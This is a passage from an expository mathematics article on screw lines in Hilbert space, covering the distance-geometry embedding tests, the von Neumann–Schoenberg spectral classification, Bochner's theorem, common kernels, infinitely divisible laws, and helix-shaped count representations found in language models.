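# Helices and Screw Lines in Hilbert Space as Exact Embeddings of the Real Line

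## Curves on which distance depends only on the parameter difference

A screw line is a continuous curve in a Euclidean or Hilbert space on which the distance between two points depends only on the difference of their parameters. If x(t) is the point at parameter t, then the chord from x(3) to x(5) is as long as the chord from x(100) to x(102). Straight lines, circles and ordinary helices all have this property when traversed at constant speed. The name comes from the helix, which is the shape of a screw thread. Around 1940 Andrei Kolmogorov, John von Neumann and Isaac Schoenberg found all such curves, including those that need infinitely many dimensions. Each one combines circular motions at various frequencies and, possibly, a straight drift.

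The subject grew out of distance geometry, which studies points using only the distances between them. Karl Menger began the systematic study of distance geometry in the 1920s. Belton, Guillot and colleagues (2018), in *A Panorama of Positivity*, trace its development from Menger to Schoenberg, who applied Fourier analysis to Menger's problems in the 1930s. Von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941) then solved the case of the real line in *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*.

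### Inner products, Gram matrices and embeddings

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, ⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ. For (1, 2) and (3, 1) it is 5. The length of a vector is ‖u‖ = √⟨u, u⟩, so (3, 4) has length 5, and two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1). Multiplying out the squared distance between u and v gives

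‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨u, v⟩.

This identity turns inner products into distances and back again, and most of the proofs in the subject are applications of it.

A Hilbert space is a vector space, of finite or infinite dimension, that has an inner product and is complete, meaning that any sequence of vectors whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Ordinary three-dimensional space is a Hilbert space. Another consists of all infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum, such as (1, ½, ¼, …), whose squared length is 4/3. A third consists of functions on the real line, with the integral of f(u)g(u) as the inner product of f and g.

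An isometric embedding places the points of one space in another so that every distance stays the same. Three points at distance 1 from one another embed in the plane as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four such points require three dimensions, where they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

The Gram matrix of a set of vectors is the table of all their inner products. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), its rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2). For any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the squared length of c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, so it cannot be negative. A symmetric matrix with this property is positive semidefinite. Conversely, any positive semidefinite matrix G factors as BᵀB, so G is the Gram matrix of the columns of B. The rank of G is the number of dimensions those columns span. When the points form a continuum, a function K(s, t) replaces the matrix, and K is a positive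 definite kernel if every finite table of its values is the Gram matrix of some vectors.

### Chord lengths of the line, the circle and the helix

For a screw line x, the distance ‖x(t) − x(s)‖ depends only on |t − s|, so the screw function F(t) = ‖x(t) − x(0)‖ determines every distance on the curve.

On a straight line x(t) = tc, where c is a fixed vector, F(t) = ‖c‖·|t|. On the unit circle x(t) = (cos t, sin t),

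F(t)² = (cos t − 1)² + sin² t = 2(1 − cos t),

which is the same as F(t) = 2|sin(t/2)|. The chord grows to 2 at half a turn and shrinks back to 0 at a full one. A circle of radius r traversed at ω radians per unit of t has F(t)² = 2r²(1 − cos ωt).

The ordinary helix (cos t, sin t, t) puts a circular motion and a straight one in perpendicular directions, so Pythagoras' theorem adds their squared chords:

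F(t)² = 2(1 − cos t) + t².

*Analytic Theories Around the Simplest Screw* (Suzuki, 2023) is a survey built around this curve. For small t, both terms of F(t)² are close to t², so F(t) is about √2·t, the distance along the helix. After half a turn the chord is √(4 + π²), about 3.72. After a full turn the circular term is zero and the chord is exactly 2π, parallel to the axis. F(t)² never exceeds t² by more than 4, so at large scales the helix is hard to distinguish from its axis.

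Most curves do not satisfy the definition. The Archimedean spiral (t cos t, t sin t) passes through the origin at t = 0, through (−π, 0) at t = π and through (2π, 0) at t = 2π. These parameter values are equally spaced, but the distances between consecutive points are π and 3π.

Without the requirement of continuity, the theory would admit some very strange functions. In *Metric Transformations of the Real Line*, Tingley (1985) considers functions with f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Any such function satisfies ‖f(s) − f(t)‖ = ‖f(|s − t|)‖, so the distance between its values depends only on |s − t|. The continuous ones are the straight lines. Discontinuous ones can be built using a basis of the real numbers over the rationals, and some of these map every interval onto the whole target space.

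A screw line is an exact embedding of the real line when the distance between s and t is defined as F(|s − t|), which is the distance between x(s) and x(t) in space. This distance can be zero for different parameters, as it is for 0 and 2π on a circle parametrized by angle. It equals the usual distance |s − t| only if the curve is a straight line. If F(t) = |t|, then for a < b < c the chord from x(a) to x(c) is as long as the other two chords together, so x(b) must lie on the segment between x(a) and x(c).

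A line can coil in three dimensions with the length of every chord depending only on the parameter difference. Von Neumann and Schoenberg also asked which altered distances on the plane, or on a Euclidean space of higher dimension, embed in a finite-dimensional Euclidean space. As Belton and colleagues record it, only constant multiples of the original distance do, so a plane cannot coil in this way.

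If a curve's inner products are translation-invariant, so are its distances, because ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨u, v⟩. Kar and Karnick (2013), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, stress that the converse is false. On the unit circle centred at the origin, ⟨x(s), x(t)⟩ = cos(s − t), which depends only on s − t. Sampled at the integers, this circle has a Gram matrix with entries cos(i − j), which is a Toeplitz matrix, meaning that it is constant along each diagonal. Shifting the circle five units to the right preserves every distance but changes the inner product to 25 + 5 cos s + 5 cos t + cos(s − t), so the Gram matrix is no longer Toeplitz. Moving the origin back to the circle's centre restores the invariance. On the straight line x(t) = t, where ⟨x(s), x(t)⟩ = st, no choice of origin makes the inner product translation-invariant.

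### Rival names

These curves have several names in the literature. "Helix in Hilbert space", "screw line" and von Neumann and Schoenberg's "screw curve" all mean the same thing. "Spiral" is the most misleading name, because the flat spirals of school geometry are not screw lines. It is still used in the standard name of one famous example, the Wiener spiral, and in the title of Bent Fuglede's 2005 article "Spirals in Hilbert Space". Tingley uses W. A. Wilson's older term "metric transformation" and calls F the scale function.

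"Screw function" is worse, because it has at least four meanings. Mark Krein used it for g(t) = −F(t)²/2, and Suzuki follows him. Kreyssig's *An Introduction to Harmonic Manifolds and the Lichnerowicz Conjecture* (2010) uses it for the squared chord, and Kar and Karnick use it for the curve itself.

| Usage | "Screw function" means | For the ordinary helix |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Schoenberg | the chord length F(t) | √(2(1 − cos t) + t²) |
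| Kreyssig | F(t)² | 2(1 − cos t) + t² |
| Krein, Suzuki | g(t) = −F(t)²/2 | cos t − 1 − t²/2 |
| Kar and Karnick | the map t ↦ x(t) | (cos t, sin t, t) |

Krein's choice is convenient because, on a real screw line, the inner product of the chords from x(0) to x(t) and from x(0) to x(s) is g(t − s) − g(t) − g(s), with no factors of two. Below, "screw function" always means F, the chord length.

### Curves inside language models

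Researchers have found curves resembling these inside language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token every layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, its activation. To see how a model represents a quantity, such as the position of a token or the number of characters since the last line break, researchers average the activations over all the tokens at which the quantity has a given value. This assigns one vector to each value. Such an assignment is a code, and its vectors trace a curve as the value runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. Researchers usually view the curve by projecting it onto its first few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors spread most, in order of variance. (For the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the first principal component is the horizontal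 axis, with 90% of the variance.) Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for character counts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and saw a twisting curve that resembles a helix. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, took (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T) as the ideal position of the count v in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. That ideal curve is an ordinary helix compressed along its axis, so it is a screw line. A learned code is a stretch of a screw line exactly when the distance between two vectors depends only on the difference between their values, so that the vectors for 20 and 30, for example, are as far apart as those for 120 and 130.

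A code covers only finitely many values, and so does any curve one could measure. Krein introduced the term screw arc for a curve that has the defining property only on a finite interval of parameters.

### The Menger–Schoenberg test

Suppose someone proposes a function F. Is there a curve with those chord lengths? Menger's answer, in the form Schoenberg gave it in 1935, applies to any set of points with distances ρ between them. Choose a base point x₀ and any finite number of other points x₁, …, xₙ, and form the matrix with entries

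Aⱼₖ = ρ(x₀, xⱼ)² + ρ(x₀, xₖ)² − ρ(xⱼ, xₖ)².

The set embeds in Hilbert space exactly when every matrix of this kind is positive semidefinite. (For infinite sets, the theorem also requires a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line with a continuous altered distance satisfies this, because the rational numbers form such a subset.) On the line, with 0 as the base point, the entries are F(tⱼ)² + F(tₖ)² − F(tⱼ − tₖ)².

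One direction follows from the identity for ‖u − v‖². If the points lie in a Hilbert space, the identity shows that Aⱼₖ is twice the inner product of xⱼ − x₀ and xₖ − x₀. So A is twice a Gram matrix and is therefore positive semidefinite.

Conversely, if A is positive semidefinite, we can factor ½A as BᵀB and place x₀ at the origin and xⱼ at the j-th column of B. The squared length of that column is ½Aⱼⱼ = ρ(x₀, xⱼ)². The squared distance between columns j and k is ½Aⱼⱼ + ½Aₖₖ − Aⱼₖ, which simplifies to ρ(xⱼ, xₖ)² after substituting for the entries of A. The rank of A is the smallest number of dimensions in which these points fit.

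That places any finite set of points. We can extend this to the whole line by first placing the rational numbers one at a time. At each step, the test guarantees that the points placed so far and the next one can be placed together. A rigid motion then returns the old points to their existing positions and carries the new point with them, using an extra dimension if necessary. Every irrational t is a limit of rationals. If F is continuous and F(0) = 0, the points for those rationals get arbitrarily close to one another, and they converge because a Hilbert space is complete. We define x(t) as their limit. The curve is continuous because ‖x(s) − x(t)‖ = F(|s − t|) goes to zero as s approaches t.

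For the ordinary helix, half of each matrix entry is

cos(t − s) − cos t − cos s + 1 + st,

and Suzuki rewrites this as (cos t − 1)(cos s − 1) + sin t sin s + st. Each of the three terms is some function of t times the same function of s. When one multiplies by weights and sums over all pairs, each term therefore becomes a perfect square, and the total cannot be negative. The three functions are the three coordinates of the helix, moved so that it starts at the origin.

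An equivalent condition, which needs no base point, is that the sum of cⱼcₖρ(xⱼ, xₖ)² over all pairs is at most zero whenever the weights c sum to zero. This leads to a second criterion, which Schoenberg (1938) gave in *Metric spaces and positive definite functions*. A distance ρ embeds in Hilbert space exactly when exp(−λ²ρ²) is a positive definite kernel for every real number λ. For small λ the exponential is nearly 1 − λ²ρ², and when the weights sum to zero the 1 contributes nothing, which leaves the previous condition. The second criterion is useful on the line because exp(−λ²F(s − t)²) depends only on s − t, and Fourier analysis completely describes the positive definite kernels of that kind.

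### A distance that obeys the triangle inequality and still fails

Some distances satisfy the triangle inequality but do not come from any curve in Hilbert space. One example is F(t) = min(|t|, 1), the ordinary distance cut off at 1. Any three parameters fit in the plane as the corners of a triangle, possibly a flat one, but some sets of four cannot be placed in Hilbert space with the distances given by F.

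Let F(t) be the distance between points whose parameters differ by t. No curve x in an inner product space, whatever its dimension, can have F(½) = ½, F(1) = 1 and F(3/2) = 1. The first two values make x(½) the midpoint of the segment from x(0) to x(1). Similarly, x(1) is the midpoint of the segment from x(½) to x(3/2). The two segments share the points x(½) and x(1), so all four points lie in order on one line, and x(0) and x(3/2) are 3/2 apart. This contradicts F(3/2) = 1.

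The matrix test finds the same contradiction by arithmetic. With 0 as the base point, the rows for ½, 1 and 3/2 are

(½, 1, ¼)
(1, 2, 7/4)
(¼, 7/4, 2).

The determinant is −25/32, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite. With weights 2, −1 and 1, the weighted sum of the entries is −½, so if x(0) is at the origin, the vector 2x(½) − x(1) + x(3/2) would need a squared length of −¼.

Taking a square root, so that F(t)² = min(|t|, 1), fixes the problem. The curve sends each t to the function that equals 1/√2 on the interval from t to t + 1 and 0 elsewhere. The functions for s and t differ on a set of total length 2·min(|s − t|, 1), so their squared distance is min(|s − t|, 1). Leonard Blumenthal had observed that replacing any distance by its square root lets every four points embed in Euclidean space. Larger sets can still fail, so the Menger–Schoenberg test has to cover finite sets of every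 size.

The example also shows that checking only integer parameters can miss a failure to embed. Any two different integers are at distance 1, so the cut-off distance min(|t|, 1) and its square root agree there. Any number of points at mutual distance 1 embeds in Hilbert space as the vertices of a regular simplex, such as a tetrahedron for four points. The distance min(|t|, 1) fails to embed only when parameters between the integers are included.

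### Equal chord lengths, congruent curves

When F does pass the test, it determines the curve completely apart from where it sits and which way it faces. Kreyssig gives a short proof. Let x and y be two screw lines with the same F, and slide both so that they start at the origin. Then

⟨x(s), x(t)⟩ = ½(F(s)² + F(t)² − F(s − t)²),

and the same formula holds for y, so the two curves have identical inner products throughout. Pick parameters t₁, …, tₖ for which x(t₁), …, x(tₖ) form a basis of the space the curve spans. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns this basis into perpendicular unit vectors, using only inner products along the way. Applied to y(t₁), …, y(tₖ), it goes through exactly the same steps with the same numbers, and every point of y has the same coordinates in its own frame as the matching point of x has in the other. The orthogonal map that carries one frame to the other therefore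 carries x to y. Curves that span infinitely many dimensions obey the same rule, with the map going from the closed span of one curve to that of the other.

Reflections count as rigid motions here. The right-handed helix (cos t, sin t, t) and the left-handed one (cos t, −sin t, t) have the same F, so distance measurements cannot distinguish them.

The same argument applies to the shifted curve t ↦ x(t + s), which has the same chord lengths as x, so a single rigid motion Tₛ carries x(t) to x(t + s) for every t. A screw line can therefore slide along itself without bending, as a bolt turns in its nut. For the ordinary helix, Tₛ is a turn through s radians about the axis together with a lift of s. Sliding by r and then by s is the same as sliding by r + s, and Tingley shows that for a curve that spans Euclidean n-space, exactly one family of motions has this property and carries x(0) along the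 curve. To find all the screw lines in such a space, it is enough to find all the families of rigid motions that combine in this way.

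## Every screw line combines circular motions and a drift

In 1941 von Neumann and Schoenberg settled which functions F can be the chord lengths of a screw line. They are exactly the functions with

F(t)² = ∫ sin²(tu)/u² dγ(u),

where u runs from 0 to infinity, γ is a non-decreasing function, and the integral of u⁻² dγ(u) from 1 to infinity is finite. The symbol dγ(u) gives the values of u between a and b the weight γ(b) − γ(a), which is never negative. Where γ jumps, a single value of u has a weight of its own, a point mass. Together the weights form the spectral measure of the curve.

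### What each weight contributes

A point mass m at some u > 0 adds m·sin²(tu)/u² = (m/2u²)(1 − cos 2ut) to F(t)². The squared chord of a circle is 2r²(1 − cos ωt), so the point mass corresponds to motion around a circle with angular frequency ω = 2u and radius r = √m/(2u). It follows that m = (ωr)², the squared speed of that motion.

At u = 0, the fraction sin²(tu)/u² takes its limiting value, t². A mass m there adds mt², the squared chord of straight-line motion at speed √m, so m, like the other weights, is a squared speed. The squared chords of perpendicular motions add, as on the ordinary helix, and the integral is such a sum with possibly infinitely many terms.

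The ordinary helix (cos t, sin t, t) has mass 1 at u = ½ for the circle and mass 1 at u = 0 for the drift. Belton and colleagues give the example F(t) = √(t² + sin² t), which has mass 1 at both u = 0 and u = 1. The corresponding helix has radius ½ and turns at two radians per unit of t.

The total mass of γ is the squared speed of the whole curve, because F(t)/t tends to the square root of that mass as t shrinks to zero. For the ordinary helix, the speed is √2. If the total mass is infinite, the curve has no finite speed and every stretch of it is infinitely long. As t grows, the contribution of the circular motions to F(t)² grows more slowly than t², so F(t)²/t² tends to the mass at zero. Long chords therefore determine the speed of the drift, which is the square root of that mass.

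The condition at infinity makes the curve continuous. Since r² = m/(4u²), the condition means that the circles with u ≥ 1 have a finite total squared radius. Each of them contributes at most m/u² to F(t)², and its contribution goes to zero with t. These bounds have a finite sum, so the total contribution also goes to zero. Without the condition, F could not be continuous. For every u ≥ 1 the average of sin²(tu) over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 is at least ¼, so the average of F² over that interval would be infinite. The squared radii of the circles with u < 1 can have an infinite sum, which is why some screw lines without any drift still go off to infinity.

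A screw line that crosses itself therefore retraces the same loop forever. Suppose F(τ) = 0 for some τ > 0. None of the terms in the integral is negative, so each must vanish at t = τ. Then there is no drift, and every u with weight is a multiple of π/τ, so F and the curve both have period τ.

The values of F on the whole line determine γ, though its values on a finite interval may not. Suzuki presents a method, due to Krein and Heinz Langer, for recovering the weights. Take g(t) = −F(t)²/2, multiply it by e^{izt} for a complex number z with positive imaginary part, and integrate over t ≥ 0. The result equals −(i/z²)Q(z) for a function Q that displays the spectrum. For the ordinary helix,

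Q(z) = 1/(0 − z) + ½/(1 − z) + ½/(−1 − z).

The poles are at the angular frequencies 0, 1 and −1, and the numerators are the weights. Suzuki's spectral measure covers both negative and positive frequencies, so it splits the circle's mass of 1 evenly between ω = 1 and ω = −1.

### A curve for every choice of weights

When γ has finitely many point masses, one can build the curve directly from circles in perpendicular planes and a line. The general construction, which Suzuki gives, uses a Hilbert space whose vectors are complex-valued functions of ω. The squared length of a vector f is the integral of |f(ω)|² against the spectral measure. The point at parameter t is the function

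x(t): ω ↦ (e^{iωt} − 1)/ω,

with the value it at ω = 0. Subtracting gives x(t + s) − x(s) = e^{iωs}x(t). The factor e^{iωs} has absolute value 1 at every ω, so the chord from x(s) to x(t + s) is as long as the chord from x(0) to x(t). Its squared length is the integral of 4 sin²(ωt/2)/ω². With ω = 2u, this is the formula for F(t)².

The ordinary helix lies in a space with three complex coordinates, one for each of the frequencies 0, 1 and −1, and the curve is (it, e^{it} − 1, 1 − e^{−it}). With weights 1, ½ and ½, its squared chord length is t² + |e^{it} − 1|² = t² + 2(1 − cos t).

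### Why no other screw lines exist

The converse starts from a screw line and finds its weights. Slide the curve so that x(0) is the origin, and let H be the smallest closed space that contains it. The rigid motion Tₛ that slides the curve along itself, carrying each x(t) to x(t + s), is an orthogonal map followed by a displacement. Since Tₛ carries the origin to x(s), the displacement is x(s), and Tₛ(v) = Uₛv + x(s) for some orthogonal map Uₛ. Because TₛTₜ = T₍ₛ₊ₜ₎, two equations hold:

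U₍ₛ₊ₜ₎ = UₛUₜ

x(s + t) = x(s) + Uₛx(t).

The first equation concerns only rotations. In a finite-dimensional space, a continuous family of this kind splits the space into perpendicular planes, each turning at its own constant rate, and directions that stay fixed. In an infinite-dimensional space, there may be no such planes. For example, let Uₛ shift each square-integrable function on the real line s units to the right. No two-dimensional subspace of these functions is carried into itself by every shift. But the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a combination of waves, turns the shift into multiplication by e^{−iωs} at each frequency ω. These frequencies form a continuum, and no single frequency corresponds to a plane in the space.

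Marshall Stone's theorem, from papers of 1930 and 1932, covers every case. If we allow complex scalars, the orthogonal maps become unitary maps, the length-preserving invertible linear maps of a complex Hilbert space. If U₍ₛ₊ₜ₎ = UₛUₜ, and if Uₛv tends to v as s tends to zero for each vector v, then Uₛ = e^{isA} for exactly one self-adjoint operator A. Self-adjoint operators are the counterpart of symmetric matrices, and A may be unbounded. Just as we can diagonalize a symmetric matrix, we can represent the vectors of H as functions of a real variable ω so that Uₛ multiplies the value at ω by e^{iωs}. The continuity condition holds here because Uₛx(t) = x(s + t) − x(s), the curve is continuous, and its points span H.

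Now take the second equation one frequency at a time. Write x_ω(t) for the component of x(t) at frequency ω. Then

x_ω(s + t) = x_ω(s) + e^{iωs}x_ω(t).

The left side stays the same when s and t change places, so the right side must too. This gives

(e^{iωs} − 1)x_ω(t) = (e^{iωt} − 1)x_ω(s).

For ω ≠ 0, therefore, x_ω(t) = a_ω(e^{iωt} − 1) for some constant a_ω, so x_ω(t) moves around a circle of radius |a_ω|, starting at the origin. At ω = 0 the equation reduces to x₀(s + t) = x₀(s) + x₀(t), whose continuous solutions are the straight lines x₀(t) = ct. For a curve in a real space, the components at ω and −ω are complex conjugates and together describe one real circular motion.

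It remains to explain the weight 1/u², which comes from using speeds in place of radii. A circle of radius |a_ω| has speed |ωa_ω|, so its squared chord is the squared speed times 4 sin²(ωt/2)/ω², or sin²(tu)/u² with u = ω/2. The vector x(1) has finite length, so the integral of 4|a_ω|² sin²(ω/2) is finite. Near ω = 0 the factor 4 sin²(ω/2) is close to ω², so the squared speeds have a finite total there, although the squared radii may not. A formula in terms of γ can thus treat the drift and the slowest circles alike. The averaging argument above supplies the condition at high frequencies, which completes the proof.

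### Who proved what

Kolmogorov published first, with two four-page notes in 1940, one on curves that a one-parameter group of motions carries along themselves and the other on the Wiener spiral and its relatives. He started from the group and gave the spectral form of such curves, whereas von Neumann and Schoenberg started from distances and recovered the group from them. Belton and colleagues credit von Neumann with seeing that Stone's theorem would give a proof entirely in terms of operators.

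The two starting points lead to the same curves in a real Hilbert space but not in a complex one. Suzuki's definition requires the complex inner products between chords to be translation-invariant, while distances determine only the real parts of these products. For example, the chords of the curve (cos t + i cos 2t, sin t + i sin 2t) have lengths that depend only on the parameter difference. But the chords from x(t) to x(t + π) and from x(t) to x(t + π/2) have an inner product with imaginary part −4 cos t, which changes along the curve, so no group of unitary maps and displacements can move the curve along itself.

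Much of the later work came from probability theory. Kolmogorov had treated a random process as a curve in a Hilbert space of random variables, where the inner product of two variables with mean zero is their covariance. In this setting, a screw line is a process with stationary increments, meaning that their covariances do not change over time. Kyoto University's *Bibliography of Kiyosi Itô* lists a 1944 paper by Itô on a screw line in Hilbert space and its application to probability. *The theory of curves in Hilbert space with stationary nth increments* (Pinsker, 1955) extended the subject to curves on which only some higher difference is stationary. The parabola t²c is a simple example because its second difference x(t + 2h) − 2x(t + h) + x(t) is always 2h²c. Masani and Robertson (1962) developed the theory of stationary processes in the time domain and left the spectral theory for later.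 *On Helixes in Hilbert Space. I* (Masani, 1972) returned to the curves themselves, and Suzuki uses the definition from that line of work.

Geometers also use screw lines. Kreyssig describes an embedding by Arthur Besse that places strongly harmonic manifolds, which are certain highly symmetric curved spaces, on a sphere so that every geodesic (the counterpart of a straight line) becomes a screw line. Kreyssig proves a classification of such spaces using von Neumann and Schoenberg's approach, without working through the curves' curvatures.

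### When the inner products are invariant too

Bochner's theorem describes the curves whose inner products, and not only their distances, are translation-invariant. A continuous function K has the property that K(s − t) is a real positive definite kernel exactly when

K(t) = ∫ cos(ωt) dμ(ω)

for a non-negative measure μ of finite total mass on the frequencies ω ≥ 0. Gustav Herglotz proved the version for integer parameters in 1911 and Salomon Bochner the version for the real line in 1933. Around 1940 André Weil and others extended the theorem to a wide class of commutative groups.

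Every such K is positive definite because cos ω(s − t) = cos ωs cos ωt + sin ωs sin ωt. The right-hand side is the inner product of two points on a circle, and a non-negative combination of positive definite kernels is positive definite. The converse follows from Stone's theorem. Let y be a curve with ⟨y(s), y(t)⟩ = K(s − t). The map sending each y(t) to y(t + s) preserves inner products, so it is a unitary map with no displacement. The component of y(t) at frequency ω is then a constant times e^{iωt}, and μ gives the squared sizes of these constants. The total mass of μ is K(0), the squared length of every vector on the curve.

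Mass at frequency zero represents a drift in γ but a constant offset from the origin in μ. For example, the circle (cos t, sin t, 5) has K(t) = 25 + cos t, so μ has mass 25 at zero. The curve does not drift, so γ has no mass there.

Kar and Karnick derive Bochner's theorem from the 1941 theorem. They apply the 1941 formula to F, where F(t)² = 2K(0) − 2K(t). Because F is bounded, they can split the factor 1 − cos ωt into two convergent integrals, which gives K(t) as a constant C plus an integral of cosines with non-negative weights. They must then show that C is not negative. For kernels that take negative values, they treat C as an eigenvalue of an integral operator. A geometric argument uses the average of y(t) over a long interval. The squared length of this average tends to C because the cosines cancel out, so C cannot be negative. C is thus the squared distance from the origin to the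 centre of the curve.

Kar and Karnick add that one cannot go the other way and start from Bochner's theorem, since curves such as the straight line have no invariant inner products. This is true of the points on the curve but not of the steps between them. Fix h and let y_h(t) = x(t + h) − x(t). On any screw line the inner products of these steps are translation-invariant, so Bochner's theorem supplies a finite measure μ_h for them. Taking differences of y_h over a distance k multiplies the weight at ω by 2(1 − cos kω). Taking differences of y_k over a distance h produces the same curve. Hence

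2(1 − cos kω) dμ_h(ω) = 2(1 − cos hω) dμ_k(ω),

and dividing μ_h by 2(1 − cos hω) gives the same squared radii whatever h is. (For a given h the division fails at some frequencies, but other values of h cover them.) At ω = 0, the constant part of the step is proportional to h and gives the drift. So Bochner's theorem does lead to the 1941 theorem, by way of the increments. The argument also yields a practical test. A code that drifts does not have a Toeplitz Gram matrix, but if it lies on a screw line, the differences between its consecutive vectors do.

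### Bounded screw lines lie on spheres

If a screw line stays within some ball, there is a unique smallest ball that contains it. Each Tₛ carries the curve onto itself, so it carries this ball onto itself and leaves the centre where it is. Since Tₛ also carries x(0) to x(s), the points x(0) and x(s) are equally far from the centre. The whole curve therefore lies on a sphere. With the centre as the origin and R as the radius,

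⟨x(s), x(t)⟩ = R² − F(s − t)²/2,

which depends only on s − t. Conversely, a curve with translation-invariant inner products has vectors of constant length and so is bounded. The bounded screw lines are exactly the ones that Bochner's theorem covers, once the origin is in the right place.

A screw line is bounded when the integral of u⁻² dγ(u) over all frequencies is finite, which also rules out any mass at zero. The integral equals 4R², where R² is the sum of the squared radii of the circles. Kar and Karnick report that von Neumann and Schoenberg showed that the limit superior of F(t)² as t grows lies between half this integral and the whole of it. So however large t gets, some chords still have lengths of about √2·R or more, and no chord is longer than the diameter, 2R.

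Every screw line with a drift is unbounded, but circular motions alone can also produce an unbounded curve. One example combines circles of radius 1 with angular frequencies 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, each in its own plane. For any fixed t, the motion around the slow circles is tiny, so F(t) is finite, and the speed of the curve is √(4/3). The squared radii have an infinite sum, however, and at t = 2ⁿ·2π/3 each of the n + 1 fastest circles contributes 3 to F(t)², so the curve leaves every ball. At t = π, 2π, 4π, 8π and so on, F(t)² is less than 7, so the curve keeps returning to within √7 of its starting point between ever longer excursions.

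These facts limit the shape of a code whose vectors all have the same length, as they do when a network rescales each activation to a fixed norm. A screw line of this kind is bounded, so it has no drift and cannot be an ordinary helix. It consists only of circular motions with a finite total squared radius, plus possibly a constant offset, and its Gram matrix is Toeplitz without any shift of the origin. Over a limited range of values, though, the constraint may be hard to notice, because a slow circle can look like a drift. An arc that turns through half a radian has a chord only 1% shorter than the arc itself.

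For bounded curves, the sign of the spectrum is a quick test of a proposed F. The distance F(t) = min(|t|, 1) cannot embed in Hilbert space because its kernel would be a constant plus ½ max(1 − t², 0), and the weight at ω > 0 would be proportional to (sin ω − ω cos ω)/ω³, which is negative at ω = 2π. If F(t)² = min(|t|, 1) instead, the weight is proportional to (1 − cos ω)/ω², which is never negative.

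### The Gaussian and exponential kernels

Kar and Karnick list the Gaussian, exponential (or Laplacian) and Cauchy kernels among the most widely used in machine learning. On the line, each corresponds to a screw line on the unit sphere with frequencies spread over a continuum. When K is integrable, as it is for these three kernels, Fourier inversion gives the density of μ at ω as (2/π) times the integral of K(t) cos ωt over t ≥ 0.

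For the exponential kernel K(t) = exp(−|t|), integrating by parts twice gives 1/(1 + ω²) for that integral, so the density is 2/(π(1 + ω²)). For the Gaussian kernel K(t) = exp(−t²/2), differentiating the integral I(ω) and then integrating by parts gives I′(ω) = −ωI(ω), so I is a Gaussian and the density is √(2/π)·exp(−ω²/2).

| Kernel, for t ≥ 0 | F(t)² | Density of μ at ω ≥ 0 | Speed of the curve | 99% of the weight lies below |
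|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(−t²/2) | 2(1 − exp(−t²/2)) | √(2/π)·exp(−ω²/2) | 1 | ω = 2.6 |
| Exponential, exp(−t) | 2(1 − exp(−t)) | 2/(π(1 + ω²)) | infinite | ω = 64 |
| Cauchy, 1/(1 + t²) | 2t²/(1 + t²) | exp(−ω) | √2 | ω = 4.6 |

On both the Gaussian and exponential curves, K(t) falls to zero as t grows, so points with distant parameters are nearly perpendicular and about √2 apart. They never come close to being diametrically opposite, as points on a circle can, because the circular motions have many different frequencies and do not synchronize.

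The two curves differ at short range, where a parameter step of 0.01 moves the point by 0.01 on the Gaussian curve and by 0.14 on the exponential one. The exponential kernel has a corner at t = 0, which requires high frequencies whose weights fall off only as 1/ω². Each frequency contributes its weight times ω² to the squared speed, so the total is infinite. If K has a smooth peak instead, the curve has finite speed.

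### The link to infinitely divisible laws

Both kernels also arise from unbounded screw lines. By Schoenberg's criterion, every screw function F gives a positive definite kernel exp(−λF(s − t)²) for each λ > 0. Each kernel describes a new screw line on the unit sphere, with squared chord 2(1 − exp(−λF(t)²)). The straight line, with F(t) = |t|, gives the Gaussian kernel, and the Wiener spiral, with F(t)² = |t|, gives the exponential kernel. For small λ the new squared chord is close to 2λF(t)², so one can approximate any screw line over any finite stretch by taking λ small and enlarging the spherical curve.

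The same kernels correspond to characteristic functions in probability. The characteristic function of a random variable X is the expected value of e^{itX}. If X is symmetric, meaning that X and −X have the same distribution, this equals the expected value of cos(tX). By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function f with f(0) = 1 is the characteristic function of a symmetric random variable exactly when f(s − t) is a real positive definite kernel. So for any screw function F, exp(−F(t)²) is the characteristic function of some symmetric X. For each positive whole number n, exp(−F(t)²/n) is also a characteristic function, and its n-th power is exp(−F(t)²). Since the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, X has the same distribution as a sum of n independent variables that share a distribution. This holds for every n, which means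 that the distribution of X is infinitely divisible.

Every symmetric infinitely divisible law arises in this way. Its characteristic function is positive, so it has the form exp(−F(t)²). For each n, the law is the distribution of a sum of n independent, identically distributed parts, each with characteristic function exp(−F(t)²/n). Hence exp(−λF(t)²) is positive definite for λ = 1/n. Taking products extends this to all positive rational λ, and taking limits extends it to all λ > 0. By Schoenberg's criterion, F is then a screw function.

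Probabilists know this classification as the Lévy–Khintchine formula. In the symmetric case, it splits an infinitely divisible variable into a normal part and random jumps of various sizes, and each term corresponds to a term of the screw line. A drift at speed c corresponds to a normal variable with variance 2c². A circle of radius r and angular frequency ω corresponds to jumps of +ω and −ω, where the numbers of jumps in the two directions are independent Poisson variables with mean r². For the ordinary helix, X is the sum of a normal variable with variance 2 and the difference of two independent Poisson variables with mean 1.

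On a bounded screw line of radius R, X has no normal part and the expected number of jumps is 2R². No jump occurs with probability exp(−2R²), in which case X is exactly zero. For the unit circle this probability is about 0.14. On an unbounded screw line, X has a normal part or the expected number of jumps is infinite, so X is zero with probability zero.

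## Screw lines that fit in finitely many dimensions

A screw line fits in a finite-dimensional space exactly when its spectral measure consists of finitely many point masses. Von Neumann and Schoenberg proved this alongside their general integral formula. As Tingley records the result, suitable coordinates then bring the curve to the form

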